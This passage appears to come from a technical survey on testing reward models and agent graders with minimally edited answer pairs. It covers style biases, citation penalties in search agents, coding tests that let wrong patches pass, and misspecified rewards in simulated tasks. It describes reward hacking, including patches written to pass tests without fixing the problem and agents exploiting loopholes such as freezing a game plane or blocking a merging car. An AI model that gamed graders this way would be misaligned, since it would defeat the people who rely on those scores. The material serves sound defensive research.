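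An edited answer counts only if it shares at least 55 percent of its words or word parts with the original. The threshold is 85 percent for mathematics and 75 percent for code, and in those two fields the edited answer must also keep every number. These checks can miss changes in meaning, because deleting the word "not" from a long answer barely changes the overlap but can reverse what the answer says.

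Liu and colleagues use the results while training a reward model. They average the margin changes and flips for each training pair into a sensitivity s, and multiply the pair's influence on training by the larger of 0.1 and 1 − s. The standard method gives every pair the same influence. They trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open language model, as reward models and measured how often each preferred the right answer on three benchmarks, in percent:

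| Benchmark | 4B, standard | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, standard | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RM-Bench, all | 69.0 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| RewardBench | 83.2 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench2 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

In the hard pairs, surface features don't predict quality well, and the smaller standard model did worse than chance. DynaCF brought it up to chance level.

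When Liu and colleagues calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4 percent, below the standard method's 69.0 percent. A pair that reveals no fault in an early version of a reward model may reveal one in a later version. A tester should therefore run the pairs on the version that will be used, and again after every retraining.

### Using the reward model to find its own errors

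All the methods so far require someone to choose which features to change. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, argue that this is a serious limit, because a reward model's errors depend on its design and training as well as on what people prefer. A list of suspicious features may therefore miss the ones that matter for a particular model. They also object that ordinary counterfactuals, which researchers create to change a model's output, mix the model's errors with cases where it correctly gives a lower score because the edit made the answer worse.

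They look for answers that are clearly good or clearly bad but receive the wrong score. For an altered good answer y′⁺ or an altered bad answer y′⁻, a failure means:

R(y′⁺) < R(y⁻) or R(y⁺) < R(y′⁻)

To find a good answer with a low score, they start with a language model π that has been trained to give good answers. At each point in the text, it proposes its five most likely next tokens, which are words or parts of words. The program scores the text with each one added and chooses the token that minimises:

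R(text so far + token) − α log π(token)

The second term favours likely tokens, which keeps the text readable. The printed formula has a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens. To find bad answers with high scores, the program uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and looks for the highest reward instead. Both searches are approximate because the reward model scores unfinished text, although it was trained on complete answers.

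Pathmanathan and Huang tried this on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers, Anthropic's HH and PKU's BeaverTails, with reward models based on Mistral 7B. They used 512 test examples from each dataset, and two other language models judged whether the altered answers were still good or bad. Random edits and edits based on a list of attributes found plenty of bad answers with high scores but few good answers with low scores. The guided search found both. Letting it choose among ten or more tokens uncovered more scoring errors on bad answers but made the text less readable.

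In one of their examples, a user asks how to attack a bank's computers. A refusal full of misplaced capital letters scored −1.2, while an answer that described methods of attack scored 2.1. The reward model ranks this pair wrongly but, as with the crash and the parked car, the two answers differ in too many ways to show why. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their method finds failures but does not explain them. A tester can look for the reason by making a minimal edit, in this case correcting the capitals, and scoring the refusal again.

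### RewardExplainer: from pairs to a list of biases

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, start from two answers that a reward model has already scored and train a language model to propose what made the difference, such as "states the conclusion first". They test each proposal with two edits:

- add the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, whose score should rise
- remove it from the higher-scoring answer, whose score should fall

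Requiring both edits to pass offers some protection against the traces of editing. If polishing adds c to the score of every rewrite, the second edit will pass only if removing the behaviour lowers the score by more than c.

The explainer first learns from GPT-4o's proposals, then trains on sets of proposals that passed both edits, paired with sets that didn't. The test used 300 new pairs of answers, with three proposals for each. For the FsfairX reward model, 48 percent of the trained explainer's proposals passed both edits, compared with 36 percent of GPT-4o's and 21 percent for an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. For two other reward models, the trained explainers reached between 38 and 45 percent. More than half of even the best explainer's proposals failed at least one edit, so a tester should check each proposal before relying on it.

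From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues inferred six possible biases. They illustrate them with a question about a program whose accuracy was 68 percent and should be around 70 percent after an update. The basic answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy", and each bias changes it slightly:

| Possible bias | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the figure in a second sentence |
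| Polished style | Says "may anticipate" instead of "can expect" |
| Mirroring | Restates the earlier 68 percent |
| Broader scope | Adds a remark about other performance measures |
| Decisiveness | Says "should expect" instead of "can expect" |
| Precise uncertainty | Claims 80–90 percent confidence in the estimate |

Not all of these edits make neutral pairs. The last one makes the answer worse, because nothing in the question supports the figure of 80–90 percent, so the original should score higher. Some users may also find the reminder of the earlier accuracy helpful. People therefore need to judge these edits too before a tester calls a change in score a bias.

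### Training on the pairs

Once a tester has found a fault, an obvious repair is to add the test pairs to the reward model's training data. This helps little if the model improves only on pairs of the same kind, so the useful evidence comes from its results on benchmarks that other people built for other purposes.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that trains reward models on both designs. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, and writes versions of an answer that are better or worse in one of them. For the neutral pairs, Crome attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them equally, since neither helps answer it. A tester can use the same kind of pair without rewriting any answers. If one of two harmless,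 irrelevant answers scores much higher, the difference must come from something other than how well it answers the question.

Srivastava and colleagues report that their reward model also improved on tests other than the rewritten pairs. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4 percent on average, and by up to 13.2 percent on the safety questions. It was also better at choosing the best of several candidate answers on separate tests of safety and school mathematics.

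He and colleagues used a control to measure how much of such a gain comes from more training alone. They inserted the biases they had found into rejected answers, so that the reward models would learn to prefer the better answer despite the bias in the worse one. As the control, they trained the same reward models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows percentage accuracy on JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark for biased judgements.

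| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Bias pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork 1.7B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The bias pairs clearly helped more than ordinary data for two of the three models. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, FsfairX rose from 70.2 to 77.8 percent with the bias pairs, but ordinary data alone raised it to 74.8, more than half of the gain. On JudgeBench, which measures general ability to judge answers, the effect of the bias pairs ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.7.

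Pathmanathan and Huang retrained their reward models with the failures they had found. On average, the new models better handled test answers altered with padding, repetition, misspelling or capital letters, although capitals were a partial exception. But accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on HH and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on BeaverTails. Further training the existing BeaverTails reward model on the failures alone left its accuracy at 51.5 percent, close to chance.

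In *DynaCF*, Liu and colleagues also tried training the reward model on the edited answers as extra preference pairs. Average accuracy over the three benchmarks was 73.8 or 74.4 percent, depending on how much weight these pairs had, compared with 74.9 percent when the edited answers were used only to measure sensitivity. Accuracy may have been lower because some edits removed useful content, so the extra pairs taught the reward model to prefer damaged answers.

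Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, compare training on rewritten pairs with a direct change to the reward model. In many reward models, a large network turns the text into a list of numbers h, and the last step is a weighted sum, r = w·h + b. Their method uses rewrites, such as longer and shorter versions of an answer, to learn which pattern in h represents each attribute. It also learns separately what all the rewrites have in common, so that the traces of rewriting don't count as part of the attribute. If C is the direction in which h changes with length, the new weights are essentially:

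w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

At λ = 1, movement along C no longer affects the score. The method sets λ for each attribute so that accuracy on ordinary preference pairs falls by no more than a fixed amount.

Across five reward models, training on the rewritten pairs raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench by an average of 2.0 points, from 52.5 to 54.5 percent, with individual changes ranging from −0.8 to +7.1 points. Changing the weights instead raised the average to 60.8 percent. On Arena-StyleConflict, where style and people's preferences conflict, the new weights raised accuracy by an average of 18.0 points. However, the benchmarks are not completely new to the method, because it uses their answers and original scores, though not people's preferences, to decide which attributes to correct.

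Liu and colleagues also used one of the corrected reward models to select answers and to train language models. In both cases, the answers were less wordy and less sycophantic, and another language model rated their quality about the same.

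## Graders of search and coding agents

A search agent answers questions by looking things up, and a coding agent changes a program to fix a reported problem. Their reward usually comes from a grader, a program that scores the finished run. These agents' logs have a separate entry for each search, retrieved passage, citation and changed line of code, so a tester can change one entry, keep everything else exactly the same, and run the grader again. This avoids the unrequested changes that come with rewriting an answer.

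Exact edits are only useful if the log is accurate. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that in 68 percent of 2,334 public records of airline customer-service agents, the grader's actions appeared among the agent's. Replaying the stored actions reproduced the recorded reward in 70 percent of the records suitable for this check, and removing the grader's actions raised this to 92 percent. The protocol in *ReplayRCA* (2026) guards against such errors by replaying the whole run before any edit and checking that every observation matches byte for byte. It also replays the original action at the point of the edit as a placebo, because the agent may act differently from there by chance.

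Both versions also need a clean starting point. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revises a widely used set of programming tasks whose grader used to run in the same workspace as the agent. Anything the agent had altered there could affect the score, even if it wasn't part of the submitted code. The revised version grades each submission in a fresh copy of the workspace.

### Three edits to a search log

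In *HERALD*, Liu and colleagues audit agents that answer questions by combining facts from several passages, which they cite by identifier. The base reward is:

R₀ = 1.15a + 1.05g + 0.30c − 0.04t − 0.80v − 0.55h − 0.004ℓ

Here, a is the quality of the answer, g measures how well the evidence supports it, and c measures whether the output follows the required form. The deductions are for tool use (t), invalid actions (v), length (ℓ) and the share h of seven warning flags that the run raises. For example, one flag marks a citation that the agent never retrieved. Each flag raised deducts 0.55/7, or about 0.08.

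The audit takes a recorded run and spoils it in one of three ways:

1. Delete all the searches and their results, but keep the answer and its citations.
2. Replace a citation with an identifier that belongs to no passage in the collection.
3. Replace a citation with a real passage that the agent's searches never returned.

For the third edit, a program looks for unretrieved passages that share words with the question and the agent's answer, and it keeps up to eight. It doesn't use the correct answer or the dataset's list of supporting passages. Liu and colleagues report one result for the top-ranked passage and another for whichever of the kept passages earns the most reward. The second result is a worst case, because finding that passage requires a grader that has access to the correct answer.

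Three exact detectors check the edits. U is 1 if the agent answers without searching, L is 1 if it cites a real passage that it never retrieved, and F is 1 if it cites a passage that doesn't exist. A pair is eligible if the edit switches the intended detectors from 0 to 1, which excludes runs that already had the fault. It is isolated if the other detectors don't change. Deleting the searches should switch both U and L, since the agent then cites passages it never retrieved. Of 600 different questions, 593 produced eligible and isolated pairs for all three edits.

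The simplest reward scores only the answer. None of the edits changes the answer, so every pair ties, and counting ties as failures gives a failure rate of 100 percent. Subtracting a penalty for tool use makes the reward worse, because deleting the searches now raises the score and the ties become inversions.

### One stronger penalty

The table shows the failure rates for R₀ and for three versions with extra penalties.

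| Reward | Searches deleted | Non-existent passage | Unretrieved passage, top-ranked | Unretrieved passage, worst case | Mean worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₀ | 0% | 0% | 4.30% | 6.66% | −0.489 |
| R₀ with a penalty for L | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | −1.689 |
| R₀ with penalties for U, L and F | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | −1.689 |
| R₀ with a larger set of penalties | 0% | 0% | 1.69% | 3.37% | −2.132 |

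R₀ already handles the first two edits. It had no failures in 593 questions, though the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5 percent. The third edit sometimes succeeds because the flag for an unretrieved citation subtracts only 0.08. If the new passage is on the dataset's list of supporting passages, the edit may gain more than 0.08 because the answer appears better supported.

The repair subtracts another 1.2 whenever L is 1. Liu and colleagues tried all eight combinations of the three penalties and found that every combination with L removed the inversions, while the rest left them at 6.66 percent. Smaller penalties left some failures, with a worst-case rate of 4.0 percent for a penalty of 0.3 and 3.2 percent for 0.6. The most that any edit gained under R₀ was 0.81375, so any penalty above that would have worked on these pairs, although a new pair could gain more.

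The failure rate also depends on how many candidates the tester tries. When BM25, a standard keyword-search method, ranked the passages, the first candidate succeeded in 4.38 percent of cases and the best of 16 in 13.74 percent. Worst-case rates are therefore comparable only if the testers tried the same number of candidates. In recorded runs from four language models, the worst-case rate under R₀ ranged from 10.57 to 19.60 percent. The stronger L penalty reduced it to zero for all four.

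### When an extra penalty makes a reward worse

The larger set of penalties includes one of 0.8 for citing a passage that isn't on the dataset's list of supporting passages. These lists are incomplete, so the penalty can apply to a reasonable citation. The larger set penalised about a quarter of the runs that followed all the audit's rules for searching and citing, mostly because of this penalty.

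In one recorded pair, the original run cited a passage the agent had retrieved but which wasn't on the list. The edit replaced it with a passage the agent had never retrieved, which avoided the 0.8 penalty.

| Reward | Calculation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | | +0.81375 |
| With 1.2 for an unretrieved citation | 0.81375 − 1.2 | −0.38625 |
| With the larger set of penalties | −0.38625 + 0.8 | +0.41375 |

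The 1.2 penalty applies only to the edited run and reverses the inversion. The 0.8 penalty applies only to the original, so it raises the margin again and the edited run scores higher.

The general rule follows from the definition of the margin. Let fⱼ be 1 if a run triggers penalty j and 0 otherwise, and let λⱼ be the size of that penalty. Adding penalties gives:

new margin = old margin − Σ λⱼ [fⱼ(worse run) − fⱼ(better run)]

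If no added penalty ever applies to the better run alone, every bracket is 0 or 1, so margins cannot rise and no new inversions appear. A penalty that applies only to the better run has a bracket of −1 and raises the margin by λⱼ. A pair with a margin of −m fails again if the added penalties that apply only to the better run total at least m more than those that apply only to the worse run. In the recorded pair, m is 0.38625 and the added penalty is 0.8. For this pair to pass with the 0.8 penalty in place, the penalty for an unretrieved citation would have to exceed 0.81375 + 0.8 = 1.61375.

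The other pairs show the same pattern. With the larger set, the worst-case failure rate was 13.92 percent for original runs that triggered the 0.8 penalty and 0.22 percent for the rest. A tester should therefore check how often good runs trigger a proposed penalty before adding it.

### Training on the repaired reward

Liu and colleagues then trained two agents from the same starting model, with the same questions, random seeds and budget of about five million generated tokens. One trained on R₀ and the other on R₀ with the 1.2 penalty for L. They tested both on 256 new questions from each of three datasets. The table shows how the agent trained on the repaired reward differed from the other, in percentage points.

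| Measure | Difference | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match exactly | +1.43 | −0.39 to 3.26 |
| Citation precision | +2.02 | 0.46 to 3.56 |
| Supporting passages found | +1.46 | 0.33 to 2.64 |
| Unsupported citations | −1.69 | −3.39 to −0.13 |

Citations improved, but it isn't clear whether the answers did. Before the comparison, Liu and colleagues had required the interval for exact answers to rule out a loss of 2 points or more on each dataset. Two datasets met this requirement, but MuSiQue did not. Liu and colleagues also applied the third edit to the new agents' runs and scored the results with R₀. The edit succeeded less often on runs from the agent trained on the repaired reward, by 2.7 points on one dataset and 2.3 on another, with no clear difference on the third.

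The behaviour that the penalty targets did not become rarer. The agent trained on R₀ never cited an unretrieved passage in 3,840 test runs, so there was nothing to reduce. The other agent did so seven times, which is too few to show an increase. The program that makes the edits can look through the whole collection, but an agent sees only what its searches return. To cite any other passage, it would have to guess or remember the identifier.

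The fault was also rare during training, when the penalty applied to 18 of 58,368 runs. Those 18 runs are unlikely to have caused the improvement in citations. Each reward was used in only one training run, and two otherwise identical training runs can drift apart once a single update differs. The intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for this drift. The audit shows that the penalty corrects the ranking of the tested pairs, but it is still unclear whether it produces a better agent.

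### How group normalisation cancels a penalty

Even those 18 penalties didn't all reach the learner. The agents trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of runs for the same question, here eight, and learns from how each compares with the rest. It converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one run in eight receives a 1.2 penalty, the group mean falls by 0.15. Before the division, the penalised run loses 1.05 relative to the mean and the other seven gain 0.15 each. If all eight receive the penalty, the mean also falls by 1.2, so each run's difference from the mean stays the same and the penalty has no effect.

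The 18 penalised runs belonged to seven groups, and in two of these the penalty cancelled exactly. Liu and colleagues attribute the cancellation to every run in a group receiving the penalty, but by their counts this can't be true of both groups. Two such groups would contain 16 penalised runs, leaving only two for the other five groups, each of which had at least one.

A second mechanism could account for the discrepancy. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO*, a paper on training with several rewards at once, that rewards of 0 and 1 in a group of two produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 2, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. The same can happen in a group of eight. If seven runs earn 1 and one earns 0.4, their advantages are 0.38 and −2.65. A penalty of 1.2 lowers the worst run to −0.8, but the advantages don't change, because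 the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap. This happens only when the seven unpenalised runs have equal rewards and the penalised run is already the worst, so the learner was already moving away from it.

*GDPO* normalises each reward separately before adding them up, which preserves more of these differences. This doesn't help with a penalty that applies to every run in a group, because there is no difference to preserve. To find out how much a new penalty will change the training signal, a tester can sample groups from the starting policy and calculate the advantages with and without the penalty.

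### Wrong patches that pass their tests

A coding agent submits a patch, a set of changes to existing code. The grader runs a set of tests and typically gives 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. Most tasks come with a reference patch that is supposed to be correct. If a wrong patch passes, it scores 1, the same as the reference. It still scores higher than attempts that fail, so training could make such patches more common, as with the robot that opened the wrong drawer.

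Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often tests let wrong patches through. The main sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. A language model tried to write patches that would pass without solving the problem. A pass alone doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, so each one went through several steps:

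1. Run the task's own tests on the patch in an isolated copy of the project.
2. Compare its changed lines with the reference patch, ignoring spacing and comments, and discard it if they match.
3. Have a language model write a script that calls the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs, and mark the inputs that the problem report describes.
4. Run the script twice with the reference patch and drop any input whose result varies.
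5. Run it with the suspect patch and look for different results.

With an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, 14 tasks had a passing patch. On three, the only passing patches were copies of the reference, which left 11 tasks, or 22.4 percent. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate averaged 57.8 percent over three runs. Both models had seen part of the reference patch. Without that help, the newer model's rate fell to 32.0 percent, and 31 percent of its supposedly wrong patches were the reference solution. The rate therefore depends on both the tests and the attacker.

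A patch that behaves differently from the reference may still be a valid solution. Counting only differences on inputs from the problem report lowers the rates to 8.2 percent for the older model and 21.8 percent for the newer one.

Wrong patches also appeared in real training data. The public collection SWE-smith includes agent runs that its creators selected because the submitted patches passed the tests. Rajan executed 873 of these patches and found that 19.4 percent differed from the reference on an input described in the report. Language models then reviewed the differences, and no person checked their judgements. The first review judged 6.9 percent of the 873 patches wrong, and other ways of combining the reviews gave rates between 6.4 and 10.5 percent.

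Audits of the same benchmark can produce very different results. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concluded that 34.4 percent of 4,487 passing submissions on five benchmarks violated a requirement of their task. On one of these benchmarks, DeepSWE, the rate was 43.5 percent, while Rajan confirmed only 0.9 percent of 1,344 passing patches as wrong. The two audits examined different submissions, and Rajan's rule was stricter, requiring both a different result on a stated requirement and agreement among three model reviews. A patch that didn't meet both conditions could still be wrong.

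### Turning a wrong patch into a test

The usual repair is to add a test. According to Yao and colleagues, a test proves that a patch is wrong if it meets three conditions:

- It checks something that the task requires.
- The reference patch passes it.
- The suspect patch fails it.

After the repair, the reference still scores 1 and the wrong patch scores 0, so the margin changes from 0 to −1. The first condition keeps the test from requiring arbitrary details of the reference. For example, if the task is to return a list of users in any order, a test that requires the reference's alphabetical order would fail correct patches. The second condition catches mistakes in the test.

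Such mistakes are common. When Rajan had a language model write repair tests, 61.9 percent of those with a clear result failed on the reference patch. Typical causes were a wrong import and an expectation that contradicted the documented behaviour.

Running a test is a more reliable way to find out whether it works than asking another language model. In 92 cases, a model serving as judge rated a test as blocking its wrong patch. Execution could settle 61 of these judgements, of which only 31 were correct. In one round, seven tasks were repaired according to the judge, but execution confirmed only one. The first version of Rajan's paper relied on these judgements and reported nine of 11 tasks as repaired.

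Rajan also found two errors in the audit's own code that had raised no warning. Some repair runs had loaded wrong patches other than the ones already confirmed. Another script applied whichever parts of a patch fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Any tester who edits code could make the second mistake and score a version nobody intended. The program should stop with an error if an edit doesn't apply in full.

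With execution checks in place, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data. In a sample from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, a second collection, 9 of 384 patches were wrong, and all 9 now fail a test that the reference passes. These tests catch the known wrong patches but may miss others. Dan and colleagues had repaired or removed 480 of 731 tasks for their new benchmark, yet Rajan's attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

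Testers can also check a grader without an attacker by damaging a correct result. For a set of scientific tasks, Rajan damaged the outputs of the reference solutions in simple ways, such as scaling the numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows or removing values. Five of the 40 graders gave full marks to a clearly wrong output. An agent looking for shortcuts had tried four of these five tasks and failed them all, so a search for shortcuts can miss faults that comparing correct and damaged outputs reveals.

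Weak tests did little harm to trained models in one small experiment. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models on 250 short programming tasks. One group was rewarded using the original, weaker tests, about three per task, and the other using about 100 automatically generated tests per task. In the main comparison, the weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks scored with the stronger tests, the two groups differed by only 0.20 points, with a 95 percent upper bound of 0.75. Programs that passed only the weaker tests did not become more common during training.

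The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, so larger models might learn to exploit the same weaknesses. Zhang could predict which tasks would reward wrong programs by sampling solutions from the untrained model and checking which passed only the weaker tests. These predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the wrong passes rewarded in training. A review of 2,821 such passes confirmed only 48 percent of the programs as wrong, so failing a stronger set of tests doesn't prove that a program is faulty.

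### Tests that reject correct solutions

Graders can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8 percent they checked functions that the task description didn't mention.

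In one example, the tests import a function by a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before the tests check its behaviour. The audit covered only difficult tasks, where such flaws are more likely, so the 59.4 percent rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but the tasks it didn't cover may also have flaws.

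OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports a similar audit of the original SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30 percent of its 731 tasks are broken. Agents supervised by researchers marked 200 as broken, and engineers marked 249. The faults included tests that were too strict and tests that missed incomplete solutions. Dan and colleagues did their own review of these tasks and found 141 whose main defect was that the tests required something the instructions never stated.

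A tester who corrects a wrong patch may therefore get a score of 0 for a perfectly good correction. The possible results are:

| Wrong patch | Corrected patch | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The grader ranks this pair correctly |
| 1 | 1 | The tests miss the fault |
| 0 | 0 | The tests are too strict, or the correction is faulty |
| 1 | 0 | The tests miss the fault and also reject the correction |

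The last row is a score inversion, so a learner would get more reward for the wrong patch than for the correct one. If the designer only adds a test for the fault, both patches will score zero. The designer also has to relax the strict test or state its requirement in the instructions.

Before drawing conclusions from such a pair, the tester should check that the reference patch passes and an empty patch fails. Dan and colleagues confirmed this for all 642 tasks in their new version. However, the reference patch will pass even if the tests require its own function names, so this check can't detect tests that are too strict. To detect those, the tester needs a correct solution by someone who hasn't seen the reference patch. Dan and colleagues had an engineer write one from each set of revised instructions, and kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests. If several independent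 solutions fail the same test, the test is probably flawed.

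## Checking the test on reward functions with known faults

The test is only useful if it finds most real faults and rarely reports false ones. To measure both, a tester can run it on reward functions whose faults are known. No published study seems to have done this for minimally corrected pairs. The closest result is Luo and colleagues' nine correct predictions about robots, but their check compares a bad run with its competitors rather than with a corrected version.

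### A blind trial

A trial needs two people, so that whoever runs the test doesn't know the answers:

1. The first person collects sound reward functions and plants a fault in about half of them, such as a weight that is too small or a missing term. A written key records which ones are faulty and how.
2. The second person, the tester, receives all the functions in random order, without the key or the number of faulty ones.
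3. The tester chooses behaviours, builds corrected pairs, calculates the margins and gives a verdict on each function, following a rule written down beforehand.
4. Both then compare the verdicts with the key and count the hits, misses and false alarms.

The tester may read the reward functions, as testers usually can in practice, but must not be told where the fault is. If the tester already knows that a function rewards circling, finding the inversion is easy, and the trial doesn't show whether anyone would have thought of circling.

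The sound functions are the negative controls. They should include some that look suspicious, such as a true reward multiplied by ten or with potential-based shaping added. If the tester reports a fault in the shaped version, the two runs probably stopped in different places. Runs that followed all the rules served as a similar control in the audit of search agents.

The rule for a verdict matters as much as the pairs. Suppose that 1 percent of pairs show a false inversion because of a clumsy edit or an incomplete record, and that a real fault produces inversions in 5 percent of start states. With 60 independent pairs, two possible rules give these results:

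| Report a fault if there are | False alarms on sound functions | Hits on faulty functions |
|---|---|---|
| One or more inversions | 45% | 95% |
| Three or more inversions | 2% | 58% |

Neither rule is satisfactory. It is better to count an inversion only after a second person has checked the edit and replayed both runs. This could remove most of the false inversions without losing the real ones. That person must not see the key either.

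### What a positive result is worth

The following numbers are invented to illustrate a trial with 40 faulty and 40 sound functions:

| Verdict | Faulty (40) | Sound (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Fault reported | 32 hits | 4 false alarms |
| No fault reported | 8 misses | 36 correct passes |

The hit rate h is 80 percent and the false-alarm rate f is 10 percent. In this trial, 32 of the 36 reported faults are real, or 89 percent. That figure depends on the decision to make half of the functions faulty. If a share p of the reward functions in ordinary use is faulty, the probability that a reported fault is real is:

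hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

| Share of faulty functions | Reported faults that are real | Passes that hide a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 2% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |
| 78% | 97% | 44% |

The last row uses the proportion of published driving rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked, which was seven of nine. If faults are that common, the tester should already suspect one, so a positive result adds little and a pass is weak reassurance. The row also assumes that the test detects 80 percent of these faults, which is optimistic, because comparing the crash with a minimally corrected version would have missed the fault in the earlier example.

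A trial of this size measures the rates only roughly. Four false alarms among 40 sound functions are consistent with an underlying false-alarm rate of about 4 to 23 percent. If one function in ten is faulty, 69 percent of reported faults would be real at the lower rate, but only 28 percent at the higher one. When faults are rare, the trial therefore needs many sound functions to narrow this range.

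### Nine flawed rewards with known true rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) provides nine proxy rewards that could serve as the faulty rewards in a trial. They cover four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars on a motorway, setting social-distancing rules during the Covid pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetes patient, and flying a plane in the video game Riverraid. Each proxy comes with a true reward. Pan and colleagues trained agents on the proxy and measured what happened to the true reward as they made the agents more capable, mostly by giving them larger neural networks.

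| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weight | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weight | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Measure | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the place where cars merge | Scope | Yes |
| Covid | Penalises harm to health too little | Weight | No |
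| Covid | Ignores political cost | Measure | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weight | No |
| Riverraid | Includes a penalty for shooting | Measure | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk but not the cost of treatment | Measure | Yes |

In four of the five harmful cases, the change was sudden. With the proxy that rewarded average speed, agents with small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the others slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway could keep theirs, but the stopped car made the average journey longer.

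A designer who trained only a small agent would have seen nothing wrong. The difference in reward between a run with a blocked car and one with a merging car doesn't depend on network size, so the test could reveal this fault before training, though somebody would still have to think of blocking the car. A simple correlation check would not have helped much, because Pan and colleagues found that most of the proxies correlated strongly with their true rewards.

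These tasks are convenient for a trial because the simulators can replay edited actions and the true rewards are known, so the true return can replace human judgement about which version is better. The true rewards can also serve as negative controls. But nine proxies are too few to measure a hit rate well. Even if the test caught all nine, the true rate could be as low as 72 percent at 95 percent confidence. Proxies that share a simulator are also not fully independent.

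Whether the four proxies that did no visible harm are faulty depends on the definition of a fault. All nine proxies are faulty if any difference in ranking counts, but only five are if the difference must make a trained agent worse, and that number may change with more training. Pan and colleagues recorded no drop in true reward for the Riverraid proxy that undervalues smooth movement, but in another experiment, apparently with the same flaw, longer training first raised and then lowered the true reward.

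The other Riverraid proxy is a harder case. It rewards the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward is the game score. Larger agents survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so the proxy worked well. But some agents found a bug that freezes the plane at the start of the level, where it survives without shooting. A tester who corrected such a run by letting the plane fly would probably find an inversion. This would be a false alarm according to the last column of the table, but the loophole is real, so the key should record the known loopholes in each function as well as the effect of training on it.

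### Which of the three fault types a pair can expose

Nobody seems to have run the minimal-correction test on these nine rewards. What follows is reasoning about what it should find, not a result.

The test can miss a wrong weight. Suppose the true reward subtracts 1 per minute of travel and 1 per hard acceleration, and the proxy differs only in subtracting 0.2 per hard acceleration. A correction that removes ten hard accelerations without adding travel time raises the true return by 10 and the proxy return by 2, so the pair passes. If the correction also adds m minutes, it raises the true return when m is below 10 but raises the proxy return only when m is below 2. An inversion therefore appears only if the correction adds between 2 and 10 minutes.

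The smallest correction will often give up very little and fall below this range. To find wrong weights, the tester should correct the same run in several ways, each giving up a different amount of something else that the reward measures. The amount at which the corrected run stops scoring higher than the original shows how the proxy weighs the undesirable behaviour against what was given up, and people can say whether they agree with that weighting.

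A wrong measure should be easier to expose if the pair contains a situation where the two measures disagree. In a hypothetical example, ten cars are on a 3 km stretch of motorway. If one car stays blocked, the other nine drive at 30 metres per second. If it merges, all ten drive at 25.

| Run | Average speed | Average journey |
|---|---|---|
| Car blocked for ten minutes | 27 m/s | 160 s |
| Car merges | 25 m/s | 120 s |

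While the car is blocked, the proxy gives the worse run 2 more points per step, so it ranks the two runs in the wrong order. In most other traffic, faster cars also have shorter journeys, so a pair of runs taken there would pass the test.

Pan and colleagues also count a missing concern, such as the political cost in the Covid task, as a wrong measure. Their larger agent tightened restrictions early, before the public could see many infections. If a tester corrects this by delaying the restrictions a week, more people may fall ill and the restrictions may have to last longer. The proxy counts only these disadvantages of the delay, so it scores the early restrictions higher. If people consider the political cost more important, the pair shows an inversion. If the delay made no difference to health or the economy, the proxy would score both versions the same.

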